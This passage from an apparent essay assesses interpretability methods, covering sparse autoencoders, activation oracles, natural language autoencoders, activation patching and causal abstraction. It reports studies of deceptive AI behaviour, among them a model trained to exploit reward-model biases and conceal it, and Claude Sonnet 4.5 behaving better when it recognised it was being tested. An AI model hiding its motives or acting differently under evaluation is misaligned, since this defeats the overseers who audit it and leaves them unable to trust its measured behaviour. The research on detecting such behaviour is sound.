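Peng and colleagues make a better case for agreement by predicting it. They argue that if the hypothesis is true, larger SAEs should keep the most common features that smaller ones found, and SAEs trained on different sets of texts should share the features that are common in both sets. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents.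 Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across different collections of text. In a few cases, a broad latent that had split into narrower ones reappeared in a larger SAE, which counts against the view that latents just keep splitting as SAEs grow.

The baseline was principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. Most of its directions didn't match across collections, and at best 15% did. Since this method also finds directions, the shared assumption of linearity can't by itself explain why the SAEs agreed. The shared assumption of sparsity might explain it, as might regularities in language that every collection contains. Running the same comparison on an untrained model would help separate these explanations.

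### The case for using them anyway

Some defenders of SAEs accept much of this criticism but say it concerns the wrong use of SAEs. For a concept that a researcher can already name, an ordinary probe is a natural alternative to an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that when Kantamneni and colleagues gave ordinary probes a better way of combining information across tokens, much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, and Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. An unreliable instrument can still be good at this if researchers treat each latent as a hypothesis to test by other means.

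This defence is reasonable, and it matches how Anthropic uses SAEs. The company looks for latents that are active in conversations where a model behaved worryingly, then investigates those latents further. But the defence doesn't help with concepts that an SAE misses, because researchers then have no latent to investigate.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a model's wrong answer. The model answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 (the correct answer is 88). An ordinary SAE, which takes one token at a time, mostly showed latents for digits and arithmetic. An SAE trained on the average activation over a whole turn of the conversation showed latents for wrong answers to number puzzles. However, a language model could pick out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using the averaged latents, compared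 with 95% using the ordinary ones.

### Descriptions in words

Newer tools describe an activation in English instead of dividing it into latents. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to take activations as input alongside text and answer questions about them. They used about a million training examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came just before. They tested the resulting oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

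Users of an oracle assume that what it learned on easy questions carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows, and that its answers come from the activation. They don't have to assume that features are sparse or linear. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little information. The question itself may suggest a plausible reply. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a fine-tuned oracle has a blind spot for a particular concept.

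Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without needing a question from the researcher. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error, as with an SAE, but an NLA encodes the activation in English instead of latents.

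The reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persisted through the rest of training, and some of the assumptions in them about what goes on inside a model may have too.

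A text can also be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that reconstruction tests only whether a text picks out the right activation. Denamganaï tested this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) on one published natural language autoencoder (NLA), using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing. All the false claims were about the conversation, which anyone can check. The test did not cover claims about the model's own processing, which are the main reason for using an NLA.

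Longer training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that mentions of plausible methods for solving a maths problem became less common late in training, even as reconstruction kept improving. They reduced false claims by briefly rewarding statements that a language model judged true, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed what the text has to predict, from a single activation to the range of activations compatible with it. This limited the growth of false claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

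Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE latents. This is better evidence than agreement between two SAEs, because an NLA doesn't assume that features are linear or sparse. But SAE latents tend to match broad concepts, and NLA descriptions were already more reliable about broad themes than about details. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA correctly identified the subject but named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Agreement on the theme doesn't support such details, and a reader could have got the theme from the passage.

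The two tools gave different results in a more demanding test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An SAE showed latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned reward-model bias and even the study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

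The SAE's failure may have more to do with its training text than with linearity, since in earlier work an SAE trained on the invented documents had helped auditors succeed. The NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so the NLA might have succeeded by using information about the study that the verbaliser already contained, without finding it in the activation. However, descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but didn't mention reward models. The choice of layer should have made little difference if the verbaliser had only been repeating information it already contained.

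## Checking a reading by changing the model

Researchers test their readings of activations with interventions, because a reading can be accurate even if the model doesn't use what was read. Hacking thought evidence from interventions was the best reason to believe in things nobody can see. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997), he argued that physicists regularly manipulate unobservable entities to produce new phenomena and to study other parts of nature. His main example was a device that produces beams of electrons with aligned spins, which physicists used to show that the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right.

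This view, which philosophers call entity realism, holds that people may believe something exists if they can reliably use it to produce effects elsewhere, even if they doubt the theories about it. Hacking thought physicists must already be convinced that electrons are real before they can use them as tools. His argument was "not that we infer the reality of electrons from our success", as quoted in Ruyant's *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*. The argument is hard to interpret, and Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* sets out five readings of it. Critics have objected that a manipulation can seem successful even when the supposed entity doesn't exist.

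That objection is more serious for language models than for electrons. Physicists could build their device only because they already knew a lot about how electrons behave, but a researcher can add any list of numbers to an activation and observe the effect without knowing what the list represents.

### Three kinds of intervention

Interpretability researchers commonly intervene on a model in three ways, much as a biologist uses a glass needle to intervene on a cell. In ablation, they set an activation, or its reading along one direction, to zero or to its average value. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction. They can also set a latent to a chosen value. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum value. When asked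 the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk" before the change and "Walk across the bridge" after it.

To illustrate activation patching, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and storing the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's normal activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

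Researchers can also patch along a single direction **v** of length one. If the two inputs give activations **a** and **b**, patching from the first into the second gives

**b**′ = **b** + (**v** · **a** − **v** · **b**)**v**

The edit replaces the reading along **v** and leaves everything at right angles to **v** unchanged. Even if the output changes as expected, the model may not store the relevant information along **v**.

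### A patch that works by another route

Makelov and colleagues built a toy network in which that conclusion fails. The network takes an input x, computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output therefore always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The first unit also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero in normal use.

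Suppose a researcher patches from input 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), into input 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1).

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two readings are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch adds their difference, 4/√2, times (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is (2, 2, 0). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃, although h₃ is still 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from h₁, where it has no effect, and wrote half of it into h₂, which the network does not otherwise use.

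Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, pass on the position of the repeated name. The MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, seemed to contribute very little. It computes 3,072 values, which a matrix then reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything later.

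Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the name's position. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log-odds. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappeared on average, and anything higher means it reversed.

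Makelov and colleagues' search found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that scored 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP scored −8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, its score fell to 13.5%. They also searched the residual stream, the running total of earlier layers' outputs that later layers read. The direction they found there scored 140.7%, and still scored 127.5% without the corresponding part. The MLP result looks like the toy network's false route, and the residual stream result looks sound. They could still find misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such directions don't depend on anything the MLP learned.

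This also affects attempts to edit facts in a model's weights. Hase and colleagues found that an edit could succeed in a layer that didn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost disappeared. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route, so its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

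### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the patches reveal real facts about how networks distribute information, and that sound explanations would also count as illusions under the same definition.

Wu and colleagues use h₃ in the toy network as their example, since everyone agrees that it carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They patched from input 5 into input 1 along the second part alone and got 1.8 instead of 5. h₃ would therefore be an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

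The figure of 1.8 comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, in a patching formula that requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 and h₃ passes, but (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes because its effective part points in the same direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable in the toy network, but when scaled correctly it passes both directions instead of rejecting the good one.

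Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this network are artificial. Rotating its coordinates gives an equivalent network in which the supposedly illusory direction has the role of h₃. Their case therefore depends mainly on GPT-2, where the test did separate the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also objected to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the log-odds score can mislead, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50%. But GPT-2 normally prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% lowers this to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect even if the answer usually stays the same. Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues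 trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction that simply forced one answer would therefore have passed.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues would regard a dormant route as interesting causal structure, which it is for someone studying what the network could do. Someone asking how GPT-2 produced "Mary" needs to know the route it actually used. Even then, one could describe the MLP as playing no part or as containing two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think widespread cancellation is unlikely, but they admit that their view assumes MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units, which the patching result doesn't establish.

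### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers often want to test a whole algorithm, not just one direction. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might check whether the first or second name is repeated, then output the other one. Causal abstraction is the claim that a network implements such an algorithm at a higher level of description. To test it, researchers need an alignment map, a function that pairs the model's activations with the algorithm's variables.

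Each trial uses two inputs. Researchers run the algorithm on the first input but give one variable the value it would have had on the second. To make the corresponding change in the model, they use the alignment map to convert an activation into new coordinates, replace some of them with their values from the second input, and convert the result back into an activation. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the model then gives the same answer as the algorithm.

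If the map is a rotation, its coordinates are directions, in line with the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, there is always one that matches a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof has five conditions:

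- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives a different activation for every input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation corresponds to only one input. A sufficiently complicated map can use this to make every swap produce an activation that leads to the right answer, but then the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

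The last condition excludes untrained networks, but Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in them experimentally. They took language models from the Pythia family with random starting weights, which couldn't do the task with the two names, yet flexible alignment maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. As with the random directions in BERT, the method succeeds so easily on a meaningless case that its success elsewhere can't show that it has found something meaningful.

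Allowing only linear maps blocks this trivial result. But that restriction is an assumption about the model, and interventions were supposed to provide support that doesn't depend on such assumptions. The restriction can also affect where a variable appears to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but the difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

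There is still good evidence that training produces something these tests can detect, because a much simpler map is enough for the trained model than for the untrained one. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

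Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive, but they can't formally justify preferring it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Testing on new names is more demanding. When the training and test sets shared no names, the learned map failed to generalise, which suggests it had partly memorised its examples. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model and testing the learned map on new names would catch many false matches, even without a theory of how models encode information.

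### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a well-controlled intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes.

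When researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect might therefore mean either that a component is unimportant or that later components compensated for its loss. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation the component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later values should change and which should not.

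Interventions can also put a model into states that no input would produce. The toy network's (3, 2, 1) is one example, since natural inputs always give (x, 0, x). But patching the sound direction h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input would produce either, so unnatural activations aren't always misleading. The state (3, 2, 1) is misleading because h₂ affects the output and has a value it never normally takes. The same can happen in steering, where researchers often push a latent far beyond its usual range. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering on Llama 3.1 but found that it was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. If a researcher tries to confirm what a latent means by steering and fails, the settings might simply have been wrong.

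Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add a further complication. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so replacing the original with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the reconstruction error:

**h**′ = **h** + D(**z**′ − **z**)

Here **h** is the original activation, **z** and **z**′ are the latents' values before and after the edit, and D is the matrix of the SAE's directions. If the researcher changes no latents, **z**′ equals **z** and the activation does not change. Any effect must therefore come from the edit, though the new activation may still be unnatural.

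Interventions also need to be compared fairly. CLaS-Bench, a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, tests whether researchers can control the language in which a model replies while keeping the reply relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that directions computed from differences between average activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for the equivalent method using SAE latents. However, the first method acted on layer 20 and the SAE method on layer 25, and the two also differed in which layers were available and how researchers selected the settings. The result therefore favours the plain-activation method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the SAE method scored lower because the SAE divides activations into worse directions.

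### What should count as success

Some researchers want to keep causal tests but make them stricter. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that a latent's activity on ordinary text does not, in general, predict what happens when someone changes the latent. The toy network shows why, because h₂ is zero for every input and so observation can't reveal its weight of 2. If the weight were −2, the network would behave identically on every input, but the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 would give −3 instead of 5.

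Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability of the correct answer. One used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the activation. The other used a linear probe trained on ordinary prompts. For ablations that had any effect, gradients gave the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for a latent that was active only on earlier ones. Gradients are better for choosing an intervention, but they don't show what role the latent plays.

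Stricter tests also leave researchers to decide what they are testing. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has argued that it makes no sense to ask whether obesity causes death without saying how someone would change a person's weight, since diet and surgery are different interventions and may have different effects. Similarly, a claim that an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful. Some researchers conclude that people always choose the causal variables before any test, so they should publish their definitions and check by hand that the labels fit.

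This view is right about the order of events, but some choices still do better than others. Sutter and colleagues' map failed on new names regardless of what anyone thought of the variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, holding that evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. A new kind of intervention may then separate two explanations that had seemed equivalent.

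Others would judge interpretability tools mainly by what people can do with them. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for goals that nobody can test yet. It had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' balance of reconstruction and sparsity, but felt this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had expected SAE-based probes to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reached the same conclusion as Peng and colleagues, that SAEs are more useful for discovery than for finding known concepts.

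The team's main example of success is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector, the rate rose to about 8%.

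This is closer to Hacking's electron beam than most interpretability experiments are, because the researchers used one thing they had found inside the model to investigate another. A vector could still have side effects unrelated to recognising tests. Comparing it with other vectors of the same length would help rule that out.

The pragmatic approach treats practical success as central, as does instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not truly describe anything unobservable. But Nanda said he wanted insights that are "true and useful", and he values objective tasks partly because researchers easily fool themselves. He takes success on a task as evidence that an insight is true, whereas an instrumentalist could be satisfied with the success alone.

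One critic of the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, so a focus on useful results may discourage people from doing the most important work. Task success is also limited as evidence. Patching along h₃ or along (1, 1, 0)/√2 always gives the toy network the same output, so the two directions would score equally on any task judged by that output. The patches would have different effects only if h₁ stopped tracking the input, in which case the patch along h₃ would still work but the one along (1, 1, 0)/√2 would do nothing.
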